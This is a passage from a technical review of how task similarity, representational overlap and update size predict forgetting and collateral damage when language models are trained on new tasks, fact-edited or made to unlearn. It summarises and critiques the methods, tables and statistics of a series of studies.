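Much of the research on similarity and forgetting builds on *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, in which Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found that similarity between tasks can reduce forgetting or increase it. They trained image classifiers on one task and then on another, mostly using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A network that first learned to tell two animals apart, such as deer and dogs, forgot less if the second task was another pair of animals than if it was a pair of vehicles. But a network that first learned two animals and two vehicles together, and then trained on a new pair of animals, forgot the old animals more than the vehicles.

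Their explanation is that the first task determines which differences the network represents. A network trained only on deer and dogs has not learned to separate animals from vehicles, so its representations of any second task overlap heavily with those of the first. When overlap is this high, a slightly less similar second task causes more forgetting. A network that has learned all four categories represents animals and vehicles separately, so further training on animals barely affects its performance on vehicles. Both results are consistent with forgetting being worst at intermediate similarity.

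To test this, they added a third category, "other", to the first task and filled it with images from classes that appeared in neither task. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it forgot less. The images in the two main tasks stayed the same, so a separate encoder would have given them the same similarity score as before. This is good evidence for measuring similarity inside the model being edited, at least when its training history is unusual.

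They then varied similarity continuously by blending images and labels from the first task into the second. Forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends. Another experiment, with 100 classes of images, resembles a targeted edit more closely. The network learned six broad categories, and the researchers then swapped the species in two of them, medium and small mammals. Of the four unchanged categories, the network forgot large carnivores the most, and this was the category most similar to the two that changed.

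Ramasesh and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether overlap between features causes forgetting. They took a small network that had learned to tell cars from planes, froze its features, and trained only the last layer on cats and horses, after rotating the features of the new images by a chosen angle. The rotation changes how much the two sets of features overlap but leaves the images and labels alone. A large rotation reduced forgetting, and when the two sets were fully perpendicular, the network kept its old predictions even though its final weights had changed considerably. Overlap therefore causes forgetting in this setting. However, this result follows from the algebra when only the last layer trains, so the experiment can't show how much overlap matters when the features also change.

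The lost accuracy was also largely recoverable. In one ResNet image network, accuracy on the first task fell from 77% to 59%, but a linear classifier trained on the damaged network's internal activations reached 76%. Most of the information was still there, but the output layer no longer used it correctly. The early layers had changed little, and restoring the layers nearest the output to their earlier weights also recovered much of the accuracy.

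### Features and readouts

Blending changes the images and the labels together, so it can't show which kind of similarity matters. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) separates the two kinds of similarity. A fixed random network, called the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. Switching to a new teacher gives the student a new task, and the researchers control exactly how similar the two teachers are.

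In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, enough to learn both tasks perfectly. The student keeps its first layer when the teacher changes but gets new output weights. Forgetting was worst when the cosine between the two teachers' input weights was intermediate, as in the image experiments. Lee and colleagues also derived equations for the error during training, and these closely matched the simulations.

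A follow-up by Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, offers a mechanism. After the first task, one of the student's hidden units produces nearly all of its output and the other is inactive. If the second teacher is identical to the first, the student reuses the active unit, which already has the right weights. If the second teacher is unrelated, the student mostly uses the inactive unit. At intermediate similarity, the student uses both, and gradient descent changes the active unit's weights enough to partly lose the first task, so forgetting peaks. The same peak appeared when they trained a small network on blended images of clothing. They also found that the overlap between the units used for the two tasks generally kept rising with similarity, while forgetting rose and then fell. Predictions based on this overlap alone would therefore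 rank nearly identical tasks as the most likely to cause forgetting, although they are among the least likely.

In the 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues also varied feature similarity and readout similarity independently in wide networks. Two tasks have similar features if they depend on the same properties of the input, and similar readouts if they combine their features in the same way. For example, separating odd from even digits and separating small from large ones can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles require different features but can share a readout.

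When either feature similarity or readout similarity was held fixed, forgetting typically peaked at an intermediate value of the other. The combination that caused the least forgetting depended on when forgetting was measured. Maximum forgetting during training was lowest when the two tasks had unrelated features and identical readouts. Forgetting at the end of training was lowest when the tasks were identical, because learning the same task again with new output weights caused a temporary loss that further training repaired. Many targeted edits stop after a few steps, so they may end before this recovery happens.

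Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, found a formula for a linear network that uses the same output weights for both tasks. Let $\rho_a$ be the correlation between the tasks' features and $\rho_b$ the correlation between their readouts. The error on the first task after learning the second, as a multiple of the untrained network's error, is

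$$\rho_a^2\,(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1)$$

| Readout similarity $\rho_b$ | $\rho_a = 0.2$ | $\rho_a = 0.5$ | $\rho_a = 0.8$ | $\rho_a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 2 |

The top row is the case that Goldfarb and colleagues analysed for heavily overparameterized models, with its peak in the middle. In the other rows, forgetting rises across the whole row. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows that a peak exists only if $\rho_b$ exceeds $2\sqrt{2}/3$, or about 0.94, so the two tasks must require almost the same outputs from the same features. The value of 2 in the bottom right corner means that the network ends up worse at the first task than if it had never been trained. Hiratani found the same asymmetry in a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits. Scrambling the pixels for the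 second task left performance on the first largely intact, but changing the required outputs pushed it below chance.

Counterfactual edits fall near the bottom right corner of the table, so the formula supports expecting their damage to grow steadily with similarity rather than peak in the middle. Lee and colleagues' results probably differ because their student has separate output weights for each task, which protect the first task from direct conflict. A language model uses one output layer for all tasks, so Hiratani's setup is the better guide.

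Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, reached a similar view with a toy model whose features they specified. Tasks that activated the same features but relied on different ones interfered the most, and tasks with no features in common interfered the least. On this account, "intermediate similarity" in the earlier experiments means shared features with conflicting uses. Adding layers made forgetting much worse, and even tasks with no shared features then suffered some forgetting, so a score of zero overlap is less reassuring in a deep network. They also followed features through a small vision transformer and found that its earlier layers changed as it learned new tasks, contrary to the stability that Ramasesh and colleagues reported. They treat this result as preliminary, but it makes it harder to say which layer a similarity score should use.

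### Distortion in a synthetic knowledge graph

These experiments all train a network on a new task, whereas a fact edit is meant to change a single answer. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) built a model in which they could edit one fact and check all the others. They arranged the same 2,048 numbered entities around each of three rings, in a different random order on each. Each ring has eight relations, one for each neighbour one to four steps away in either direction. The training text consists of random walks, in which each entity is followed by a relation and then by the entity that relation leads to.

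A two-layer transformer learned between 94% and 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It could also answer most two-step questions it had never seen, which suggests that it had learned the rings and not just a list of facts. Its internal representations of the entities also formed rings.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, between one and four steps away on the ring. To measure the effect on the model's geometry, they computed the distance between the representations of every pair of entities, before the edit ($D_\varnothing$) and after it ($D_*$). The distortion is

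$$R(D_*) = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing\rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is zero if the edit leaves all the distances unchanged. They call severe distortion "representation shattering".

| Steps from old answer to new | Distortion, edited ring | Accuracy change, edited ring (points) | Accuracy change, uninvolved ring (points) |
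|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 21.9 | −67.0 | −67.0 |
| 3 | 26.2 | −77.1 | −76.1 |
| 4 | 27.9 | −77.9 | −77.9 |

A single edit destroyed most of the model's knowledge unless the new answer was right next to the old one. Even corrective edits, which fix a fact the model had got wrong, lowered accuracy by 22 points on average. Across these corrective edits, distortion correlated strongly with lost accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$).

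Distortion can't predict damage before an edit is made, because computing it requires the edited model. The number of steps between the old and new answers is known in advance and does predict how destructive an edit will be. But it describes only the edit, so it can't predict which other facts will be damaged. Similarity to the edited fact would have been little help with that either. The model represents the three rings in separate clusters, yet the damage was as bad on a ring that the edit did not involve as on the edited one.

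The link between distance and distortion is also less regular than Nishi and colleagues suggest. Under ROME, about three-quarters of the increase in distortion comes between one step and two. With three newer editing methods, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, distortion on the edited ring was slightly lower at four steps than at three. The experiment also covers only a small part of the range, since it stops at four steps on a ring of 2,048 entities.

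The relation between distortion and lost accuracy also differs between methods. For four-step edits, AlphaEdit distorted the uninvolved ring about a quarter as much as ROME did (7.0 against 28.7), but accuracy there still fell by 66 points, compared with 78 for ROME. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that stronger distortion generally goes with worse results in pretrained models, but cautions that distortion does not by itself imply failure.

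Nishi and colleagues argue that varying the distance comes close to intervening on the geometry, and that this is compelling evidence that distortion causes the loss of accuracy, though they do not claim proof. Alternatively, a more distant answer may require a larger update to the weights, which could cause both the distortion and the errors. A better test would vary the distortion while keeping the size of the update fixed.

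### Which facts about a subject break

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, studied which facts an edit damages. They generated two sets of artificial facts about 200 entities and 50 relations. In one set, any two entities were equally likely to be linked, while in the other, a few "hub" entities had many links and most had few, as in real collections of facts. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture until the models recalled about 99% of the facts, then edited them with ROME.

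In every model, at least 99% of the facts that shared only a relation with the edited fact survived. Far fewer facts about the same subject did. The table shows how many of these same-subject facts survived. For those that survived and those that broke, it also shows how similar their relation was to the edited one and how densely other answers clustered around theirs in the model's final layer.

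| Facts and model depth | Same-subject facts that survived | Relation similarity (broken / survived) | Object density (broken / survived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even links, 6 layers | 57% | 0.59 / 0.49 | 0.37 / 0.38 |
| Even links, 12 layers | 40% | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.35 / 0.34 |
| Even links, 24 layers | 36% | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.40 |
| Hubs, 6 layers | 48% | 0.45 / 0.37 | 0.47 / 0.46 |
| Hubs, 12 layers | 25% | 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.62 / 0.62 |
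| Hubs, 24 layers | 17% | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.40 |

Facts about the same subject share the edited key, so a developer can't use the leak to predict which of them will break. Relation similarity helps because it was higher for the broken facts in all six models and can be computed before the edit. But Takahashi and colleagues give only averages, and some of the gaps are small, so it isn't clear how well the score would distinguish individual facts that will break from those that won't. Object density is an even weaker predictor. The difference between broken and unbroken facts is close to zero in most of the models, and in one the density is lower for broken facts, although Takahashi and colleagues describe it as consistently higher.

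A third measure, also called distortion, divides the change in a fact's final representation by the change in its subject's representation. It was higher for the broken facts in every model. This result is close to circular because all facts about one subject share the same denominator, so the measure picks out the facts whose representations moved the most. Computing it also requires the edited model.

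Takahashi and colleagues also asked which subjects cause the widest damage when edited. The rank correlation between a subject's number of links and the overall loss of accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.94 in the models with hubs, but about 0.3 in the models with even links. The number of links is a useful warning sign that needs no access to the model's internals. But an edit mainly breaks facts about its own subject, and a hub has more of them to break. Any similarity score should have to predict damage better than a plain count of the facts about the subject.

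The distance the edit moved the subject's representation predicted the damage less reliably. Its correlation with the damage was 0.64 and 0.71 in the two shallower hub models but −0.05 in the deepest.

The deepest hub model also shows that a large leak can be harmless, and the size of the leak was a poor guide to the damage there. On average, the edit changed the edited layer's output 80% as much for facts that shared only the relation as for facts about the edited subject. Yet 99.8% of the facts that shared only the relation survived, compared with 17% of those about the edited subject. One possible reason is that ROME searches for a change that flips the answer for one subject, and the same change may not flip the answer when added to another subject's representation.

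### From small models to large ones

Both experiments applied ROME to small transformers. The damage reached every ring in Nishi and colleagues' model, but it was almost entirely confined to one subject in Takahashi and colleagues' models. Crowding among the keys may explain the difference. Nishi and colleagues' model has 24 embedding dimensions, so if its feed-forward block has the usual fourfold width, the keys of 2,048 entities must share 96 dimensions, and most will overlap with many others. Takahashi and colleagues gave each of their 200 entities five names, which makes 1,000 keys. A GPT-2 model of standard width has at least 3,072 dimensions for these keys, enough for them all to be perpendicular.

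A large pretrained model has far more dimensions than either small model, but it also stores far more facts, and these experiments can't show which of the two it resembles. If it is crowded, damage will be widespread, and a similarity score will do little to separate the facts that break from those that don't. If it has room to spare, damage should be more local and easier to predict.

The synthetic facts are also much simpler than real ones. Takahashi and colleagues point out that each of their entities and relations is a single token with a fixed representation, while real names often span several tokens and have representations that depend on context. The designer of synthetic facts also knows how they are related, whereas anyone editing a pretrained model has to infer this from its activations.

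Nishi and colleagues also tried a version of their experiment on GPT-2 XL, editing the model to place 25 European cities in other countries. For each city, they compared an edit to the country closest to the original in the model's representations with an edit to the farthest. The farther edit distorted the representations more, as on the rings, but by only 15% on average. On the rings, moving the new answer from one step away to two increased the distortion twelvefold.

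## Forecasting the damage from fact edits

GradSim, the gradient cosine that Qin and colleagues introduced, is the usual starting point for forecasting what a fact edit will do to a large pretrained model. They tested it on RippleEdits, a benchmark that pairs each edit with questions about other facts. The answers should change with the edited fact in four of its six tasks and stay the same in the other two. They edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT. For each related fact, they measured how often 50 sampled completions contained the right answer, how much the log-probability of that answer rose, and how this rise compared with the rise for the edited fact.

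### Gradient similarity and wanted changes

On the four tasks where answers should change, facts with a higher GradSim adapted more successfully. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, reached 0.85. The scatter plots show two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. The overall correlation can be high even if GradSim is barely related to adaptation within either cluster, so reporting a separate correlation for each would help.

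They also examined three kinds of failure, two of which produced the wrong answer "Syria" in the DiCaprio example. In the first, the model ignores a negation. The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar, and the two log-probabilities rose almost in proportion. In the second, the model gives "Syria" as his language. "Syria" had a much higher gradient similarity to the edited fact than the right answer, "Arabic". In the third, edits made to Baichuan, a Chinese–English model, in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other. GradSim between the two versions of a fact was close to zero.

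Qin and colleagues link these failures mainly to low GradSim, but GradSim is high in the negation case. GradSim seems to indicate which answers will change together, and models fail when those aren't the answers that should change together.

The most important result for forecasting damage is in the paper's appendix. On the two tasks that measure damage, GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in the right answer's log-probability. These tasks cover facts that should stay the same because they are logically independent of the edit, such as a person's birthplace after an edit to their brother's name. First-order theory predicts a negative correlation here, because an edit that suppresses the old answer should also suppress answers with similar gradients. Qin and colleagues take the result as confirmation that GradSim matters specifically where knowledge should change. It also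 means that the 0.85 correlation is evidence only that GradSim can forecast wanted changes.

### Activation similarity and the size of the shift

Baser and colleagues designed CLaRE, their activation cosine, to find changes in facts that may have no obvious connection to the edit. Their 11,427 facts cover 6,140 subjects and come from three existing datasets. For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts, with one fact to edit and one control fact to leave alone. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE and RECT, then calculated the rank correlation between each score and how far the edit had moved the control facts. The table gives the range of these correlations across the five editing methods.

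| Model | Measure of change | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Shift in all logits | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT2-XL | Log-probability of original answer | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J | Shift in all logits | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Log-probability of original answer | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama3-8B | Shift in all logits | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Llama3-8B | Log-probability of original answer | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

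CLaRE did better in all 30 comparisons, but the five editing methods are too similar to count as five independent tests. PRUNE and RECT limit the updates made by methods like ROME and MEMIT, and all five change feed-forward layers using a key from the last token of the subject's name. CLaRE takes its vector from the same token at nearly the same depth, so it probably approximates how a ROME edit affects other facts. It may do worse for edits that change weights throughout the model.

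The comparison also puts GradSim at a disadvantage, because GradSim has a sign and both measures of change ignore direction. A strongly negative GradSim forecasts a large change, but a ranking by GradSim puts that fact last, as if it would change least. The absolute value of GradSim would have been a fairer baseline.

A high CLaRE score doesn't mean that the model will lose a fact, or even that the answer's probability will change much. In GPT2-XL, "The capital of Denmark is" and "The capital of Sweden is" had a CLaRE score of 0.88, but editing Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07. Baser and colleagues list this among several similar pairs with minimal ripple effects. For another pair on the list, about the official languages of the Italian and Dutch Republics, the log-probability changed by 2.12, so the answer's probability rose or fell by a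 factor of about eight.

The wording of the prompts could explain some of CLaRE's success. In "The capital of Denmark is", the relation comes before the subject, so the vector at "Denmark" can reflect the whole template. The collection uses only 212 templates, and two facts may score highly just because they share a template or a subject. Checking for a shared template or subject would be a natural baseline, since a developer could do it without running a model, but Baser and colleagues compare CLaRE only with GradSim.

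They also repeated the analysis at every layer, using the shift in all logits. The correlation levelled off around the layer they had chosen in advance (layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama3-8B, layer 18 in GPT2-XL), where it was always within 0.01 of the best value at any layer. At the layer a third of the way up the model, it was at most 0.015 below the best. Users therefore don't need to tune the layer, at least for editing methods of this kind.

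However, some correlations in the layer analysis are lower than in the main results, although both supposedly use the same pairs and editing methods. For Llama3-8B, they range from 0.62 to 0.71 instead of 0.80 to 0.88, with AlphaEdit dropping from 0.88 to 0.65. GPT-J edited with MEMIT drops from 0.91 to 0.80. It isn't clear why the figures differ. The lower ones would still be respectable, but whether the strongest results for the newest model hold depends on which set is right.

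### How the choice of pairs raises a correlation

Baser and colleagues selected their pairs to cover a wide range of the shifts they had already seen after AlphaEdit edits. To see how much this can matter, suppose a small share of all pairs are entangled and the rest are ordinary. Suppose also that every entangled pair has higher similarity and a larger shift than any ordinary pair, but that similarity and shift are unrelated within each group.

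If a fraction $q$ of a large sample is entangled, the rank correlation is $3q(1-q)$, because the correlation comes entirely from the gap between the entangled and unentangled groups.

| Entangled share of the sample | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.75 |

If 5% of all pairs are entangled, a random sample gives a correlation of about 0.14, while a sample with equal numbers of small and large shifts gives 0.75, even though the relationship between similarity and shift is the same in both. For $k$ equally common levels of shift, the correlation is $1 - 1/k^2$, or 0.89 for three levels and 0.94 for four. On an evenly spread sample, a score that can only sort pairs into three or four broad levels could therefore match CLaRE's best results.

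Real pairs seem to behave somewhat like those in the example. When Baser and colleagues edited a single fact and plotted how much many others shifted, facts with a similarity below about 0.7 hardly changed, and above that the shifts rose steeply. Since most pairs in the collection score between 0.2 and 0.6, a random sample would consist mainly of pairs that hardly change, leaving little to rank. The plots also provide some support for CLaRE. Each plot shows the effects of only one edit, so the rise can't be due to some edits being more destructive than others.

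A low correlation in a random sample wouldn't make the score useless either. In the example, flagging the most similar 5% of pairs would catch every entangled pair, even though the correlation is only 0.14. A developer mainly needs to know what share of the flagged facts will break and what share of the facts that break are flagged. Both shares need to be measured on facts that weren't selected for their shifts, and Baser and colleagues report neither.

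A threshold of 0.7 would require far more checking in some models than in others. The most connected fact has 89 neighbours above the threshold in Llama3-8B (less than 1% of the collection), 296 in GPT2-XL, and 1,257 in GPT-J, where the fact is Kate Winslet's citizenship. These numbers are counts of similar pairs in the unedited model, not of changes after an edit, although Baser and colleagues list the neighbours as facts that the edited one "affects".

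### When closeness helps and when it harms

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured wanted and unwanted changes separately. For each edit, they collected related facts that should change and nearby facts that should not. They counted a wanted change when the model gave the new correct answer after the edit, and damage when the model no longer answered correctly but had done so before. This measures damage better than an unsigned shift does, because it includes only facts that the model has lost.

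The editing methods tested on GPT-J were ROME, MEMIT, PMET, AlphaEdit and GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to spread edits to related facts. On average, 63% of the facts that should have changed did, but so did 65% of those that should have stayed the same. This damage rate is so high partly because the facts were close to the edit. AlphaEdit, which is meant to leave stored facts untouched, had the highest damage rate, at 71%.

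Huang and colleagues then looked for properties of the unedited model that are associated with these outcomes. For each property, they sorted the edits by its value into three equal groups and compared the groups' averages. They interpret the patterns as correlations, not causes.

| Property before the edit | Wanted changes | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the edited key and nearby keys | Most common at moderate values | Rises |
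| Gradient similarity in the edited layer | Rise for most methods | Weak link |
| How tightly the keys of the facts to preserve cluster together | No comparable gain | Rises most clearly |

The first row suggests that a developer can't use one rule for both kinds of change. Closer keys at first help an edit spread to the facts that should follow it, but beyond some point they can prevent those facts from taking their own new answers. Closer keys don't have this benefit for facts that should stay the same.

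The reason is that a linear layer can't easily give very different outputs for nearly identical keys. DiCaprio's citizenship should become Syrian and his language Arabic, so the two prompts may need different value vectors. If an edited matrix $\hat W$ maps keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ to values $v_1$ and $v_2$, then

$$\lVert v_1 - v_2\rVert \le \lVert\hat W\rVert\,\lVert k_1 - k_2\rVert$$

where $\lVert\hat W\rVert$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If the keys are 0.1 apart and the values need to be 5 apart, the matrix must stretch some direction at least fiftyfold. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this inequality for any number of facts.

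They derive a similar limit for a nearby fact that must not change at all. The update can then act only on the part of the edited key that is perpendicular to the preserved key. If the update can multiply a vector's length by at most $B$ and the two keys have cosine $d$, the layer's output for the edited fact can change by at most $B\lVert k\rVert\sqrt{1-d^2}$, where $k$ is the edited key. This limit is 80% of its value for perpendicular keys when the cosine is 0.6, 44% at 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. An edit that needs a larger change must either alter the nearby fact or use a larger update.

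The weak link between gradient similarity and damage agrees with the null result in Qin and colleagues' appendix. GradSim includes gradients for millions of weights that the editing methods never change, but this is probably not the reason for the weak link, which remained when Huang and colleagues used only the edited layer's gradients. A likelier explanation is that these methods calculate their updates from keys, so key similarity determines how much of the change reaches another fact, regardless of that fact's gradient.

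The clearest warning sign for damage was how tightly the facts to be preserved cluster together, rather than how close they are to the edited fact. A developer can measure this clustering without knowing what the edit will be. But since these facts also lie near the edited one, tightly clustered facts may often be close to it too. Huang and colleagues grouped the edits by one property at a time, so their analysis can't show whether closeness to the edit improves the prediction once the clustering is known.

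### Choosing which facts to test

Similarity can also help after an edit, when there are too many facts to check them all. Wang and colleagues developed GIE (Graphical Impact Evaluation), which uses the unedited model to compute an embedding of each fact and then tests only the facts whose similarity to an edited fact exceeds a threshold. They compared this with testing the edited fact's neighbours in a knowledge graph, a network that links entities through known relations. The experiments used GPT2-XL and about 30,000 facts from Wikidata.

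Wang and colleagues report that they found 90% of the total ripple effect with GIE, using 10% of the computation that the knowledge-graph approach needed. That total combines several editing methods, some of which damaged the model so badly that perplexity rose by hundreds of points. When damage is that widespread, testing almost any small sample of facts will reveal most of it.

Their results for individual methods are more informative. The table shows the average change in perplexity at different distances from the edited facts, for edits clustered in one part of the knowledge graph. A negative number means the model assigned the facts a higher probability after the edits.

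| Edits | Distance measured in | 1 step | 2 steps | Not connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with MEMIT | Similarity graph | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| 200 with MEMIT | Knowledge graph | −0.7 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 50 with ROME | Similarity graph | 82 | 77 | 90 |
| 50 with ROME | Knowledge graph | 99 | 84 | 65 |

For MEMIT, damage falls with distance in the similarity graph, but in the knowledge graph the unconnected facts are damaged most. GIE depends on this pattern. After 50 ROME edits, however, damage falls with distance in the knowledge graph, and the unconnected facts in the similarity graph are damaged most.

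By then ROME had made the model incoherent, so this isn't a fair test of which facts a single careful edit will damage. But it does suggest that similarity is most informative while damage is still mild, though the differences for MEMIT are small. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that GIE does not capture the full effect. Testing only similar facts can't reveal damage elsewhere, so tests should also include a random sample of facts.

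### The size of the weight change

Gu and colleagues tested edited models on general tasks such as reasoning, summarisation and question answering, and found that performance tended to fall as edits accumulated. They attribute this to excessive changes to the weights, which make the model overfit to the edited facts. Their explanation does not refer to representational similarity.

Their evidence comes from ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. The absolute changes to the weights of the edited matrix added up to about 9,100 after one edit and about 63,200 after 15. The share of weights that had changed by more than 17% rose from 10% to 52%. Weight change and damage both grow with the number of edits, as does almost anything else one might measure, so these figures don't show that the weight change caused the damage.

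Gu and colleagues' remedy, RECT, comes closer to a causal test. It keeps the 40% of the update with the largest relative changes to the weights and cancels the rest. The edited models retained more of their ability to summarise and answer questions, though sentiment analysis remained a problem. The edits kept over 94% of their reliability and generalization. But cancelling part of an update also changes its direction, so the benefit may not come from the smaller size alone.

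Later work has largely confirmed that edited weights grow and that limiting the growth helps. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. The norm of the edited matrices, a measure of their overall size, grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. A larger matrix produces larger outputs, which can override information from the rest of the model. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports the same growth when developers fine-tune a few layers instead of using a dedicated editing method.

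Gupta and colleagues also found signs of overfitting. Llama3-8B assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it learned in pretraining, but 0.75 to facts edited with AlphaEdit. Their method, ENCORE, stops optimising an edit as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable, and penalises growth in the matrix's norm. With both measures, they made 10,000 edits without losing performance on general tasks.

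Preserving a model's general abilities doesn't necessarily preserve facts close to the edited ones. For MEMIT on Llama3-8B, early stopping alone delayed the loss of general abilities, but the score on CounterFact's neighbouring facts went from 51% to 50%, which is what a model would score by choosing at random between the true answer and the newly installed one. With AlphaEdit the score rose slightly, from 53% to 56%. The unedited model scored 89% in Suresh and Hariharan's reproducibility study. General abilities and individual facts may therefore need separate forecasts.

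The harm an update does also depends on which directions of a weight matrix it changes, not only on its size. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made random changes of equal norm to the feed-forward matrices of Llama3-8B. They chose which directions to change using the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into input–output directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Changes to the strongest directions sharply reduced performance on language-understanding tasks, while changes to the weakest had little or no effect.

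They also tracked the strongest directions through 2,000 MEMIT edits, made in 20 rounds. Performance deteriorated rapidly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Over the same period, the strongest directions rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their original positions. But the similarity between the original and edited matrices, when reduced to these directions, dropped sharply only after about round 15, so it would have given a late warning.

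Update size and similarity can both help explain the damage. Within one edit, the size of the update is the same for every bystander fact, and similarity helps determine which facts change most. A small update can be safe even for very similar facts, and after thousands of edits even a slight overlap may be enough to break an unrelated fact. Developers can include size in a forecast because ROME and MEMIT calculate the whole update before applying it.

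An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the size of the change. Their editing method, JNO, penalises large changes to the layer's output, and the penalty is stronger when the edited key is close to the key of a fact that should be preserved. Removing the penalty lowered the two preservation scores on Llama3-8B from 72% to 56% and from 64% to 45%. But this removes both the general limit on size and the extra weight for similarity. Making the penalty equally strong for every edit would show how much the similarity weighting contributes.

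## Forecasting the damage from unlearning

Unlearning usually targets a whole body of knowledge, so a forecast has to compare a set of texts with everything the model should keep. In the most thorough test, Su and colleagues drew 100 forget sets from their ten Wikipedia topics, ten per topic, each with 50 passages. They unlearned each set separately in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three algorithms: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens it should forget. After each run, they measured the rise in perplexity on the forget set, on other passages from the same topic and on passages from the other nine topics.

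### How far the damage spreads

In all six combinations of model and algorithm, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on the rest of its topic and least on other topics. With gradient ascent on Llama, it rose 5.20-fold, 3.80-fold and 2.42-fold, respectively. On a log scale, the rise on the rest of the topic was about 81% of the rise on the forget set, and the rise on other topics was about 54%.

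Accuracy depends much less on distance. In the same setting, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. The order is the same, but the last two figures differ by only 0.7 points. The unlearning was also weak by this measure, because the model still answered 52% of the forget-set questions correctly, down from 61%. Unlearning strong enough to remove the knowledge might spread the damage differently.

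NPO and UNDIAL were milder still and raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%. The damage ratio divides by the forget set's rise in log-perplexity, so it becomes unstable when that rise is small, which makes selectivity hard to measure. For example, if the forget set's perplexity rises by 5%, the ratio is 0.61 when another set's perplexity rises by 3% and 0.80 when it rises by 4%.

### Forecasting from the texts alone

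Su and colleagues call their forecaster an auditor. For each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set, it takes 80 numbers and predicts the damage ratio. Some of these measure a property of one set, such as the length of its passages or how tightly their embeddings cluster. Others compare the two sets, such as the distance and the cosine between their centroids. All the embeddings come from a separate text encoder, so the study tests similarity between text embeddings, not between the model's internal representations.

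They tried ridge regression, which is linear, and two methods that combine many decision trees. They trained on 90 forget sets from nine topics, cross-validated by leaving out one topic at a time, and used the tenth topic as a final test. The table gives the best regressor's R-squared in cross-validation, the same regressor's R-squared on the tenth topic, and the highest R-squared any of the three regressors reached on the tenth topic.

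| Model and algorithm | Cross-validation | Tenth topic, same regressor | Tenth topic, best regressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

A developer has to choose a regressor before seeing how it does on a new topic, so the middle column is the realistic one. There, the auditor predicts the damage from UNDIAL well and explains about half of the variation for the other two algorithms. The average error was between 0.05 and 0.09, small enough to tell a fairly selective run from one that damages everything. However, these results come from a single topic, and the choice of regressor can matter a great deal. For gradient ascent on Qwen, R-squared on the tenth topic was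 0.75 with ridge regression and 0.26 with one of the tree methods.

The cross-validation scores may also overstate how much the auditor learned about similarity. Su and colleagues describe holding out forget sets by topic, but they don't mention holding out the evaluation sets on the same topic. If those evaluation sets appeared in training with other forget sets, the auditor could have learned which ones are fragile under any edit.

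Their ridge regression gives some evidence against this explanation. The distance between centroids had the clearest effect, with greater distance predicting less damage. Features of the evaluation set alone mattered less. The next clearest effect was the typical length of the forget-set passages, which is not a measure of similarity. The individual coefficients are hard to interpret, though, because many of the features overlap. For instance, variation in passage length raised the predicted damage when length was measured in characters but lowered it when length was measured in words.

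### Two incompatible sets of correlations

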